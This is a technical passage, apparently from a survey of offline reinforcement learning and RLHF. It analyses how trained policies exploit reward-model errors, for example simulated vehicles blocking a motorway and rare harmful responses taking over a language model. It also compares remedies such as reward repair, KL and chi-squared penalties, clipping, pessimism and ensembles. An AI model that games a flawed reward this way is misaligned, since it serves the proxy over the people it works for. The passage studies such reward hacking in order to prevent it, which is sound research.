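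The strength of this guarantee depends on the weight of the penalty. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a policy's value is 0.1 below the best. Huang and colleagues' bound on how poorly that policy covers the best one, where 1 means perfect coverage, is about 1.9 with a penalty weight of 1 and about 485 million with a weight of 0.1. They also use their result to reduce the need for human labels, by collecting data from policies trained on existing, imperfect reward models and favouring those that perform best.

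### Repairing a reward function where training exploits it

Another way to use fewer labels is to check only the behaviour that the current reward function encourages. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward function that may be wrong. They train a policy on it, compare that policy's episodes with those of a reference policy, fit a correction to the reward function, and repeat. The method favours leaving the reward function unchanged where it already ranks a pair of episodes correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse episode over raising that of the better one, because the usual problem is that some bad behaviour is rewarded too highly.

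Suppose the toy chatbot's reward model overrates five harmful responses. The developer trains a policy, grades the policy's one response to each prompt, corrects the reward model and trains again. Each round corrects at least one of the five errors until the policy gives no harmful responses, so five rounds and 15 grades are enough. Fifteen random records would have a 2.5% chance of including any given one of the five.

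The repair procedure also avoids the result that, at ε = 0.01, no data distribution is safe for the toy chatbot. That result assumes data drawn from one fixed distribution, whereas the repair procedure collects new data wherever the current policy exploits an error. Even if the reward model overrated all 150 harmful responses to every prompt, 150 rounds with accurate grades would correct them all. For a language model, correcting errors one response at a time could take impractically long, so each correction has to generalize to many similar responses.

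Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method in four simulated environments: pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, traffic control and a small gardening game. In the traffic task, the faulty reward function favoured a high average speed, so the trained vehicles blocked a motorway entrance to keep other cars out. The lockdown task has three actions and 192 steps, so random logging would produce a given sequence of actions about once in 4 × 10^91 episodes. Repairing the reward function matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, and in all except traffic control it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. It worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward function eventually made the policy worse.

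They guarantee only that, for this version of the method, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing, provided that the preferences contain no errors and the comparisons include every episode either policy can produce. If the reference policy has regret 0.6, the final policy can also have regret 0.6. They prove a stronger result for a version with explicit exploration, but that result assumes returns are linear in known features, and they consider the necessary calculations intractable in environments like these.

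### Producing harmful actions in order to learn from them

Finding out that an action is harmful, rather than assuming it, requires seeing what the action does. A uniform log of 6,000 records from the toy chatbot contains about 4,500 harmful responses. Repair needs far fewer, but it works by letting the policy do what the faulty reward function encourages. With real patients, that could mean deliberately giving dangerous doses.

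One option is to collect the data in simulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their insulin policies only on simulated patients, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. But the results depend on the simulator's accuracy, which is likely to be lowest for unusual treatments with few records. A developer could treat simulated episodes as data from a slightly different environment, as in Zhang and Sinclair's analysis, but would then need a limit on how far the simulator departs from reality, including in situations that nobody has observed.

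Text has an advantage here, because people can review a response before any user receives it. At a minute each, reviewing the 77,000 comparisons in Xiong and colleagues' experiment would take about 1,300 hours, and reviewing the 80 million episodes for the combination lock would take about 1.3 million. Reviewers also make mistakes, and Xiong and colleagues cite a typical agreement rate between people of only about 70%. The preferences in their experiment and in the reward-repair tests came from computed rewards, so neither shows how well people would recognise harmful behaviour.

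A program can look harmless when read and still delete files, so a reviewer may have to run it in an isolated copy of the system, which is again a simulation. Review also covers only what the model writes during the review, so it can easily miss very rare harms, as can any test with a limited number of prompts.

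## Holding the trained policy near a reference model

When developers train a language model to maximise a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference model. The reference model typically generated the responses in the reward model's training data, so the reward model should be most accurate for policies close to the reference model. How much protection the penalty gives depends on whether the learned rewards are bounded and on how the penalty measures distance.

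### The penalty and the policy it produces

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt s, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over a of π(a|s) × ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

and for many prompts it is the average of these values. It is 0 if the two policies are identical and infinite if π sometimes gives a response that the reference model never gives. Suppose the reference model is the toy chatbot that picks at random from 200 responses. The KL divergence is then ln 4, or 1.4, for a policy that picks at random from the 50 acceptable responses, and ln 200, or 5.3, for one that always sends the same response.

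Training maximises the average learned reward minus λ × KL, where λ is the penalty weight (1/η in the notation of the earlier results on collecting data). To find the best policy, let Z be the average of e^(r(a)/λ) over the reference model's responses, and define

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/λ) / Z

Rearranging gives r(a) = λ ln[π\*(a)/π_ref(a)] + λ ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

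Penalised training therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the toy chatbot's true rewards and λ = 0.1, each acceptable response becomes about 22,000 times as likely as each harmful one, and the total probability of harm falls from 75% to 0.014%. With λ = 1, it falls only to 52%, so a strong penalty can leave harm likely even when the reward model is perfect.

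The formula given earlier for turning rewards into preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the gaps between rewards, so a fitted reward model can be off by a constant for each prompt. This doesn't change the policy, because the constant multiplies e^(r/λ) and Z by the same factor. Large gaps are more of a problem. For a gap of 10, the model predicts that people prefer the better response 99.995% of the time, and for a gap of 20, 99.9999998%. No realistic number of comparisons can distinguish these, but at λ = 0.1 the extra 10 raises the probability of the favoured response relative to the other by a factor of e^100. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, object to Bradley–Terry fitting because comparisons show which response people prefer but not by how much, so the reward error can be unbounded even when the fit is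 perfect.

### Safety theorems for penalised training

Fluri and colleagues extend their definition of a safe data distribution to training with a penalty. The penalty can be any continuous function of the policy that is smallest at the reference policy.

Their positive theorem again requires data on every state-action pair. It also assumes that the reference policy isn't already the best policy under the penalised objective with the true reward. Under these conditions, some ε above 0 guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. The best penalised policy scores higher than the reference policy on that objective while incurring at least as large a penalty, so it must earn a higher true reward. As ε shrinks, the learned rewards approach the true ones on every pair, and the trained policy approaches the best penalised policy. Without a penalty, a small enough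 ε achieves any regret threshold, but with one the theorem guarantees only an improvement on the reference policy, which for the random chatbot means a regret below 0.75.

Under the negative theorem, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives the support of a deterministic policy with regret 1 a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C). The constant C depends on the decision problem, the penalty and the threshold L, but not on the data. With so little probability on that policy's state-action pairs, the learned reward can be wrong there by up to 1 + C times the reward range, which is enough to outweigh the penalty.

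In the toy example, the penalty only slightly increases the reward error needed to produce a harmful policy. With uniform data and no penalty, overrating one harmful response per prompt by 1 gives an average error of 0.005. With λ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, a learned reward of about 1.61 for that response is enough to give it 90% of the probability, and the average error is 0.008. Uniform data are therefore still unsafe at ε = 0.01, even if a regret of 0.89 is acceptable.

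A third theorem covers the standard procedure for language models, which uses Bradley–Terry preferences, a KL penalty and comparisons between the reference model's own responses. It assumes that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, and that every prompt has at least one response with a low true reward and a sufficiently small reference probability. The data are then unsafe for any distribution of prompts. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet these conditions, because the vast majority of possible responses together receive only a tiny share of a model's probability.

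### How a rare response can take over

The mechanism is easiest to see with a single prompt. Suppose a harmful response has reference probability q and true reward 0, and all other responses have true reward 1, which the reward model gets right. Solving the formula for π\* shows that the harmful response ends up with probability m if its learned reward is about

1 + λ ln(m/(1 − m)) + λ ln(1/q)

If the training data come from the reference model, the average error is q times this amount. The required reward grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, while the response becomes rarer in proportion to q. For small q the error is therefore of order q ln(1/q), which vanishes as q falls. With λ = 0.1 and m = 0.9:

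| Reference probability q | Learned reward needed | Reward-model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.0019 |
| 1 in a million | 2.6 | 0.0000026 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.3 | 0.0000000033 |

A stronger penalty changes this only slowly. At λ = 1 and q = one in a million, the learned reward must be 17 instead of 2.6, but the error is still only 0.000017. A developer would need about three million records for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful response even once.

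Monitoring the KL divergence wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either. The policy that gives the one-in-a-million response 90% of its probability has a KL divergence of about 12. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports values from 27 to 69 for models trained to write short summaries.

Real reward models may or may not make errors this large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence from the reference model near 0, but a true reward no better than the reference model's. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, training with a KL penalty leads to good outcomes, though they say independence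 seems not to hold in practice.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrates. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the language model's ordinary output, and had a log-probability of about −1,340. By the formula above, at λ = 0.1 it would have to score about 134 higher than other responses to take 90% of the probability, but it scored 1.9 higher. A more natural text, such as a harmful answer in an unusual style, would be far more probable and would need a much smaller lead. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

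### Clipping the learned reward

The takeover at q = one in a million requires a learned reward of 2.6 on a scale where true rewards stop at 1. A developer can prevent this by clipping every learned reward to the true range. Z is then at least 1 and e^(r/λ) is at most e^(1/λ), so no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of

e^(range/λ)

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) states the same limit as a bound on the coverage coefficient. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a response with a one-in-a-million probability can't rise much above 2%. It gets that high only if nearly every other response has a learned reward close to 0. If half of the reference model's responses have a learned reward of 1, it rises only to about two in a million.

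Clipping also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. If the data come from the reference model and the average error on them is ε, the average error under a policy within this limit is at most 22,000 × ε. The trained policy's penalised objective is then at most 2 × 22,000 × ε below the best possible, because errors can make the best policy's score too low and the trained policy's too high. Keeping this gap below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.0000023, and certifying that by the earlier 3/ε rule takes about 1.3 million flawless records. Collecting that many is difficult but possible, whereas without a penalty the requirement was more than 10^2,500. The penalty is zero for the reference model, so the trained policy's true average reward is at most 0.1 below the reference model's.

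However, many rare harmful responses can add up. Suppose 10,000 harmful responses each have a reference probability of one in a million, so together they make up 1% of the reference model's output. The reward model gives each of them a reward of 1 instead of 0. The other 99% of the output is mediocre, with true and learned rewards of 0.5. Every learned reward is within the true range, and the average error is only 0.01. At λ = 0.1, training makes each harmful response e^5, or about 148, times as likely relative to the mediocre ones, so the harmful responses' total probability rises to 60%. The true average reward falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. Such errors could plausibly occur together, for example if all 10,000 responses share a style that the reward model misjudges.

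The limit is also very sensitive to λ. Halving λ to 0.05 raises it from 22,000 to 485 million. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1 and reward ceilings such as 5. Even with λ = 0.1, a reward range of 5 puts the limit at 5 × 10^21, which is no practical protection against rare responses.

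These experiments still showed that bounding rewards improves average quality. Lowering the ceiling or raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the learned reward but made a judge model prefer the responses more often. The best method replaced the reward with the predicted probability (always between 0 and 1) that people would prefer the response to one from the reference model. After one pass through the data, the judge preferred the resulting model to the starting model about 71% of the time, adjusted for length, compared with 0.1% when rewards were unbounded.

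Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average did not help, and the judge almost never preferred the model trained this way. This is probably because the running average rises as the policy exploits the reward model, which raises the ceiling too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26% to 53%, but a method that penalises large gradients did better.

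Developers estimate the KL divergence from samples of ln(π/π_ref), and they often cap that logarithm at a threshold τ to keep training stable, which can weaken the penalty. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out that this changes the objective in a way that more data can't correct. If the policy gives 90% probability to the response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, the logarithm is 13.7, but with τ = 5 the penalty includes only 5 of that. At λ = 0.1, the best policy then gives that response 90% of the probability once its learned reward reaches about 1.63, instead of 2.6 without the cap.

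### Checking the trained model's own responses

Bounded rewards also keep the KL divergence bounded. The trained policy must do at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, so its penalty can't exceed its gain in learned reward. Song and colleagues conclude that KL is at most the range of rewards divided by λ. With rewards from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which excludes the takeover with a KL of 12.

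The converse doesn't hold, because a bounded KL divergence still allows enormous changes in the probability of individual responses. A KL of 10 lets a policy raise a response's probability from about one in two billion to 50%. Some developers adjust λ during training to keep KL near a target value, which protects less well than clipping the rewards and fixing λ.

Song and colleagues use the bound on KL to compare two ways of training on the same comparisons. The online method fits a reward model, samples new responses from the language model and computes the penalty on them, all without new human judgements. The offline method, DPO, replaces the reward r(a) with λ ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] plus a constant and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so it never evaluates responses outside the data.

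They show how this can fail in an example with three responses, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose DPO fits the implied rewards of the other two almost perfectly but makes each 0.01 too low. At λ = 0.1, each of their probabilities is then about 10% too low, which leaves 9.5% for the third response. The KL divergence is infinite, but the data contain no evidence of this. Online training would produce the third response and incur the penalty.

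In general, DPO needs the reference model to cover every possible policy, which is infeasible with 10^2,500 responses. Online training with bounded rewards needs the reference model to cover only the policies whose KL divergence from it is at most range/λ. The trained policy's shortfall is then at most the product of a constant, the largest coverage coefficient among those policies, and the root-mean-square reward error. That coefficient is finite but can be extremely large, as the example with a KL of 10 shows.

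To get some of the same benefit without a separate reward model, Song and colleagues extended DPO with a KL penalty on newly sampled responses. For a summarising model with 2.8 billion parameters, the penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%.

### The chi-squared penalty

KL is a poor measure of how much reward-model errors can grow when the policy changes. Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's learned and true average reward is at most

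√(reference average of (π/π_ref)²) × √(mean squared reward error)

For the policy that gives 90% probability to the one-in-a-million response, the first factor is 900 and the second is 0.0026. Their product, 2.34, equals the actual gap (0.9 × 2.6), while the KL divergence is only 12. If the prompts in use also differ from the training prompts, a similar factor for prompts multiplies the first one.

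Apart from constants, the average inside the first square root is the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore propose penalising that divergence, defined as half the reference average of (π/π_ref − 1)². Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

π(a)/π_ref(a) = 1 + (r(a) − c)/λ

or 0 where the right-hand side is negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Since c can't be below the lowest learned reward, no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1 + range/λ. At λ = 0.1 and with rewards from 0 to 1, that factor is 11, compared with 22,000 for KL.

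Under the chi-squared penalty, the learned reward for the one-in-a-million response would have to be about 90,000 to give it 90% of the probability, and the average error would be 0.09. The error needed is about λ × m however rare the response is, because the required reward grows in proportion to 1/q. In the negative theorem, C grows like 1/q for the chi-squared penalty, which exactly offsets the response's rarity, but only like ln(1/q) for the KL penalty.

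This penalty also gives a general guarantee if the data come from the reference model. An average error of ε can shift at most a share ε/λ of the policy's probability, so with rewards from 0 to 1, the true average reward is within ε/λ of what it would be under the same penalty with a perfect reward model. At λ = 0.1, an ε of 0.01 keeps the loss below 0.1. Clipping is still useful, because otherwise one unseen error of 90,000 could make a sample-based estimate of ε far too low. With clipped rewards, about 300 flawless records support ε = 0.01, compared with 1.3 million for the same loss under the KL penalty.

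The limit also applies to excellent responses. If the reference model writes the best response once in 10,000 attempts, the chi-squared penalty at λ = 0.1 can raise that probability to at most 0.11%, while the KL penalty could raise it to 69% if all other responses had reward 0. The guarantee is therefore relative to policies that the reference model already covers well.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn the idea into a small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm ln z in its formula with z + ln z, where z = π/π_ref. Their bound on the shortfall from any comparison policy is, up to constants,

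√(C₁ × v) + λ × C₁ + v/λ

where C₁ is the comparison policy's average value of π/π_ref, and v is the mean squared error in learned reward gaps, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons. The middle term is the cost of penalising a good policy, and the last is the loss from exploiting reward errors. The best λ depends on C₁, which nobody knows in advance, and a choice that ignores it gives a weaker bound. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2 × range) from the Bradley–Terry model. That is about 7 for a range of 1 but 485 million for a range of 10.

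One of their examples shows why clipping alone may not be enough. The reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, have a probability of 1/(2n) each, and a fourth response, worth 0, makes up the rest. With n comparisons, there is a constant chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, then for n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05 the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the probability, even though all learned rewards lie between 0 and 1. The modified method gives that response about 0.5%. A KL weight of 0.15 would also work fairly well here, giving the decent response 94%, but even with the best weight for each n, the KL version improves far more slowly than the modified method as n grows.

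In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally well at the usual settings, with win rates of 56.5% for the chi-squared version and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes through the data instead of one, the win rates fell to 48% and 38%. With a tenth of the usual penalty weight, they were 51.6% and 0.5% after four passes. These are averages, so they show that the chi-squared version is more resistant to overtraining, but not that it is more resistant to rare harmful responses.

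The guarantee also depends on people's preferences following some reward function. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering one good policy is no longer enough if preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They construct two problems where the reference model covers an ideal policy with a coefficient of at most 2, but every method has a shortfall of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it has.

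### How much reward the KL penalty allows

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a method for KL-penalised learning from n records with |S| prompts and |A| responses. The method lowers each response's estimated reward by a margin for uncertainty. Its shortfall on the penalised objective is about |S||A|C/(λn) if the penalty is strong and √(|S||A|C/n) if it is weak, where C is the coverage coefficient of the best penalised policy. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

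For the toy chatbot with uniform logging and λ = 0.1, C is about 4, and reducing the shortfall to 0.05 takes roughly 480,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. At λ = 1 it takes about 23,000. But the shortfall is measured from the best penalised policy, which at λ = 1 still gives harmful responses 52% of the time. The formula also contains |A|, so a KL penalty doesn't remove the need to learn about some responses from others. Ji and colleagues report that the known bound for a method without the uncertainty margin includes a factor of e^(1/λ), which is again 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

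Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the most that learned reward can rise at a given λ. Averaging r(a) = λ ln[π\*(a)/π_ref(a)] + λ ln Z over the trained policy, and subtracting its average over the reference model, gives

gain = λ × [KL(π\*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π\*)]

For the toy chatbot at λ = 0.1, the two divergences are about 1.4 and 6.1, so the gain is 0.75 and the average reward rises from 0.25 to almost 1. Scoring samples from the reference model gives an estimate of the gain before any training. In tests on safety and summarising tasks, about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough.

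If the reward model is wrong, the formula describes only the gain in learned reward. The loss in true reward depends on e^(error/λ), so lowering λ magnifies the effect of errors exponentially. The sample-based estimate can also miss a rare response that takes over the policy. In the example with the one-in-a-million response, the best penalised policy gains about 1.4 in learned reward, but there is a 99% chance that 10,000 samples from the reference model would not include that response, in which case the estimated gain would be 0.

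Training methods that learn from samples may miss the response for the same reason. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two widely used reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the theoretical limit at every KL divergence they tested. Generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward came close to the limit. That procedure makes a response at most N times as likely, so even with N = 10,000, the one-in-a-million response would have at most a 1% chance of being chosen.

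## Penalising or excluding policies the data do not cover

A penalty for leaving the reference model depends on how far a policy moves from that model, not directly on what the data show about the responses the policy moves towards. A more direct approach is to avoid policies that the data cover badly, without trying to learn how good those policies are. Training can either lower their estimated value or exclude them.

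### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

Pessimism means assigning each policy the lowest value consistent with the data, then choosing the policy with the highest assigned value. Jiang and Xie explain it using a bandit problem, which has a single state and an unknown average reward for each action.

Suppose a log for one prompt contains 1,000 records of response A, with an average reward of 0.8, and four records of response B, all with a reward of 1. In truth, B earns 1 only half of the time, so its true average is 0.5 and its four perfect records are luck. Pessimism works as follows:

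1. Average the logged rewards. This gives 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so a greedy rule, which picks the highest estimate, chooses B.
2. Work out how far off each estimate could be. Hoeffding's inequality, with a 5% risk of error shared between the two responses, gives margins of 0.05 for A and 0.74 for B.
3. Subtract the margins. A's true average is at least 0.75, and B's is at least 0.26.
4. Choose the response with the highest lower bound, which is A.

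With many poorly sampled responses, the greedy rule will almost certainly choose one that is worse than A. If there are 199 responses like B, each logged four times, about 12 have perfect records on average, and the chance that none does is about 3 in a million. Splitting the 5% risk among all 200 responses raises the margins to only 0.07 for A and 1.06 for the others. All the others then have lower bounds below 0, so the pessimistic rule still chooses A.

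Learners that can experiment often do the opposite and choose the action with the highest plausible value, because trying it will settle the question.

### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

The guarantee for the bandit has a short proof. Let a\* be the best action, â the chosen one, R the true average reward and R⁻ its lower bound. Then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) because the bound is valid, and R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a\*) because â has the highest bound. So

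R(a\*) − R(â) ≤ R(a\*) − R⁻(a\*)

The shortfall is at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound, however uncertain the other actions are. The same argument works with any other action in place of a\*, so the pessimistic choice is not much worse than any action that the data cover well.

Jiang and Xie prove a similar result for MDPs. For any comparison policy π′, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy π̂ is, up to a constant factor,

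J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ V/(1 − γ) × √(C(π′) × ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n)

where |F| is the number of candidate value functions and |Π| the number of candidate policies. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate has the same bound, except that the largest coverage coefficient of any candidate replaces C(π′). Pessimism also needs Bellman completeness only for the comparison policy, although F must still contain every candidate's value function.

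With the toy chatbot's concentrated log, C is 1.1 for the policy that always sends the favourite response and 1,990 for one that never does. By these bounds, a pessimistic learner needs about 1/1,800 as many records as a greedy learner to do nearly as well as the first policy. With the careful log, the bound for the greedy learner is infinite, while the bound for the pessimistic learner uses a coefficient of 50.

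These methods do not help if the log covers no good policy. Suppose the log contains acceptable responses to the first prompt but only harmful ones to the other two. The best covered policy then has regret 2/3, and the guarantee allows the trained policy to have the same regret. For the second and third prompts, the logged responses earn 0 and the unlogged ones have a lowest plausible value of 0, so pessimism scores them equally.

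### Allowing for errors in a learned reward

A developer with a learned reward can apply pessimism to the reward-model error. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the lowest value a policy could have if the learned rewards are off by at most ε on average under the data distribution. If nothing else limits the true rewards, that value is

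learned value − ε × C(π)

The worst case puts all the error on the pair that the policy visits most often relative to the data, even if the true reward there would then fall outside its usual range. If true rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case value is still a valid lower bound, but it can be lower than necessary, and even below 0. Maximising the worst-case value gives a policy whose shortfall from the best policy is at most 2ε times the best policy's coverage coefficient. The same proof bounds the shortfall from any other comparison policy, using that policy's coverage coefficient.

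For the toy chatbot, this reduces the possible regret from 1 to about 0.04. With uniform data and ε = 0.01, the reward model can assign a reward of 1 to two harmful responses per prompt, so a policy that maximises the learned reward can have regret 1. The pessimistic rule subtracts 0.01 × 200 = 2 from the value of any deterministic policy. If a policy picks at random from m responses to each prompt, C is 200/m and the deduction is 2/m. The best policy under this rule therefore picks at random from all 52 responses with a learned reward of 1. Two of those are harmful, so the regret is 2/52.

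Picking at random from the 50 acceptable responses has a coefficient of 4, so the regret is at most 0.08 for any reward model with this error. Fluri and colleagues' theorem that no data distribution is safe for this chatbot at ε = 0.01 still holds, but it applies to training that fully maximises the learned reward.

The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of responses. Suppose the reference model generated the data and responds acceptably to each prompt at least 90% of the time. A policy that filtered out all the reference model's bad responses would have a coefficient of at most 1/0.9, so with ε = 0.01 the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most about 0.022. However, the developer has to know ε, and underestimating it makes the deduction too small. The guarantee also covers only average reward, so rare disasters remain possible.

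### Getting a valid measure of uncertainty

A finer approach gives each state-action pair its own margin. If rewards are linear in known features φ, linear regression provides one:

margin(s, a) = β × √(φᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ / n)

where β depends on the number of features and the confidence level. In an MDP, the method subtracts the margin in every round of value fitting. Jiang and Xie show that the final shortfall is at most twice the total discounted margin along the comparison policy's path.

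The margin, like feature-based coverage, is only as reliable as the features. In the version of the chatbot with ten groups of responses, 6,000 uniform records give every response a margin of about 0.04β, including a harmful response in a mostly acceptable group.

The learner can also do without separate margins. It keeps every candidate model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, then values each policy at its lowest return under any of them. With the careful log, a model in which the unlogged responses earn 0 fits as well as one in which they earn 1, so the learner keeps both and its policy avoids those responses. This method doesn't require knowing the coverage coefficient, which in an MDP depends on unknown transition probabilities. An efficient algorithm exists for linear value functions, but each policy update sums over all actions, which is impossible when each action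 is a whole text.

Both approaches usually lose their guarantees when applied to neural networks. Jiang and Xie report that researchers commonly apply the linear formula to the outputs of a network's last layer, which invalidates the guarantee. Searching for the worst model is a minimax problem and hard to tune, and practical implementations use simpler updates that also lose the guarantee. A margin must also be right for responses unlike any in the data, and the developer has no records of such responses to check it against.

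Developers therefore often train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining such an ensemble are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined reward = −λ × ln(average of e^(−r/λ) over the ensemble)

This is the average reward after an adversary has shifted weight towards the lowest-scoring models, at a cost of λ times the KL divergence from equal weights. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same λ as in the penalty on the policy. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a reward of 1, and the other two give it 0:

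| Rule | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Combined formula | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Average minus variance/(2λ) | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 |

The variance rule is exact if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, but here it doesn't. At λ = 0.1, the rule gives a figure below the score of every model in the ensemble. With only five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

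The bigger problem is that the models can all make the same mistake. If all ten give a reward of 1 to harmful answers in a rare style, every rule in the table also gives 1. This could easily happen when the models learn from the same comparisons and none includes that style.

### Minimising worst-case regret instead

Pessimism about value can be needlessly cautious. Suppose response A is certainly worth 0.5, and response B could be worth anything from 0 to 1. A pessimistic policy always chooses A, so its regret is 0.5 if B turns out to be worth 1. Always choosing B has the same regret if B is worth 0. Choosing each half of the time limits the regret to 0.25 in either case. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that maximising the worst-case value and minimising the worst-case regret can lead to different policies.

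The better choice depends on what the developer wants to avoid. Minimising regret makes sense if B might be an excellent answer that the data miss, but it is a poor choice if B might be dangerous, because the policy would send B half the time.

Wang and colleagues derive the policy that minimises worst-case regret when the learned rewards for a prompt may be wrong by up to a fixed total amount. For three responses with learned rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 and a total possible error of 0.5, this policy assigns probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and its worst-case regret is 0.24. Maximising the worst-case value instead gives the first two responses 50% each, ignoring the difference in their learned rewards, and the worst-case regret is 0.30.

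Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the regret-minimising policy has at least as high a true reward as the value-maximising one. But if the reward model ranks a harmful response highest, a policy that chooses it 60% of the time does worse than one that chooses it 50% of the time. As the allowed error grows, the regret-minimising policy approaches a random choice among all responses, which for the toy chatbot has regret 0.75.

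To train language models, they turn the rule into a small bonus for high-scoring responses that the current model rarely gives. The allowed error grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, using one reward model for training and a separate one as the judge. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives the highest improvement in the judge's score during training, averaged over five runs.

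| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, no added protection | 1.27 |
| PPO, no added protection | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

In this test, pessimism about value and both ensembles did worse than no protection. But the figures are peaks found afterwards using the judge's scores, and a developer without such a judge wouldn't know when to stop training.

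### When the highest estimate is good enough

A KL penalty can remove the greedy learner's need for data on every candidate policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the e^(1/λ) limit on how much likelier the penalty lets any response become when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Data that cover the reference model therefore cover every policy that penalised training could return, up to that factor. They prove that simply fitting a reward model and optimising it brings the penalised objective within α of its maximum if the number of comparisons is at least

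(6/λ) × e^(2/λ + 1) × C × ln(N/δ) / α

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference model, and is 1 if that model wrote both responses in every comparison.

With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and C = 1, the formula gives about 12,000 comparisons at λ = 1 and about 8 trillion at λ = 0.1. So greedy learning is enough in theory when the penalty is strong, but the guarantee has little practical value when the penalty is weak. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six actions and λ = 1, greedy learning did almost as well as more elaborate methods. The simulations collected new data throughout, so they don't test learning from a fixed log.

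How a developer fits the rewards matters for both greedy and pessimistic learners. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive regret bounds for both from a reward model's average squared error in estimating the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. If a judge scores every response to a prompt 0.3 too low, the same response still scores highest. Fitting differences between rewards removes such offsets, and Lee and colleagues give an example where this succeeds but fitting the rewards themselves fails. With linear reward models, however, fitting differences can increase random error, so neither method is always better.

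### Excluding actions or policies outright

Sachdeva and colleagues compare several remedies for logs that lack some actions. The simplest is to forbid every unlogged action and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Importance sampling is then right on average for every remaining policy, but the policy can never choose a good action that the log lacks. Each time it acts, the system also has to check which actions the logging policy could have taken. After several rounds of training on data from earlier policies, this may mean running all of those policies.

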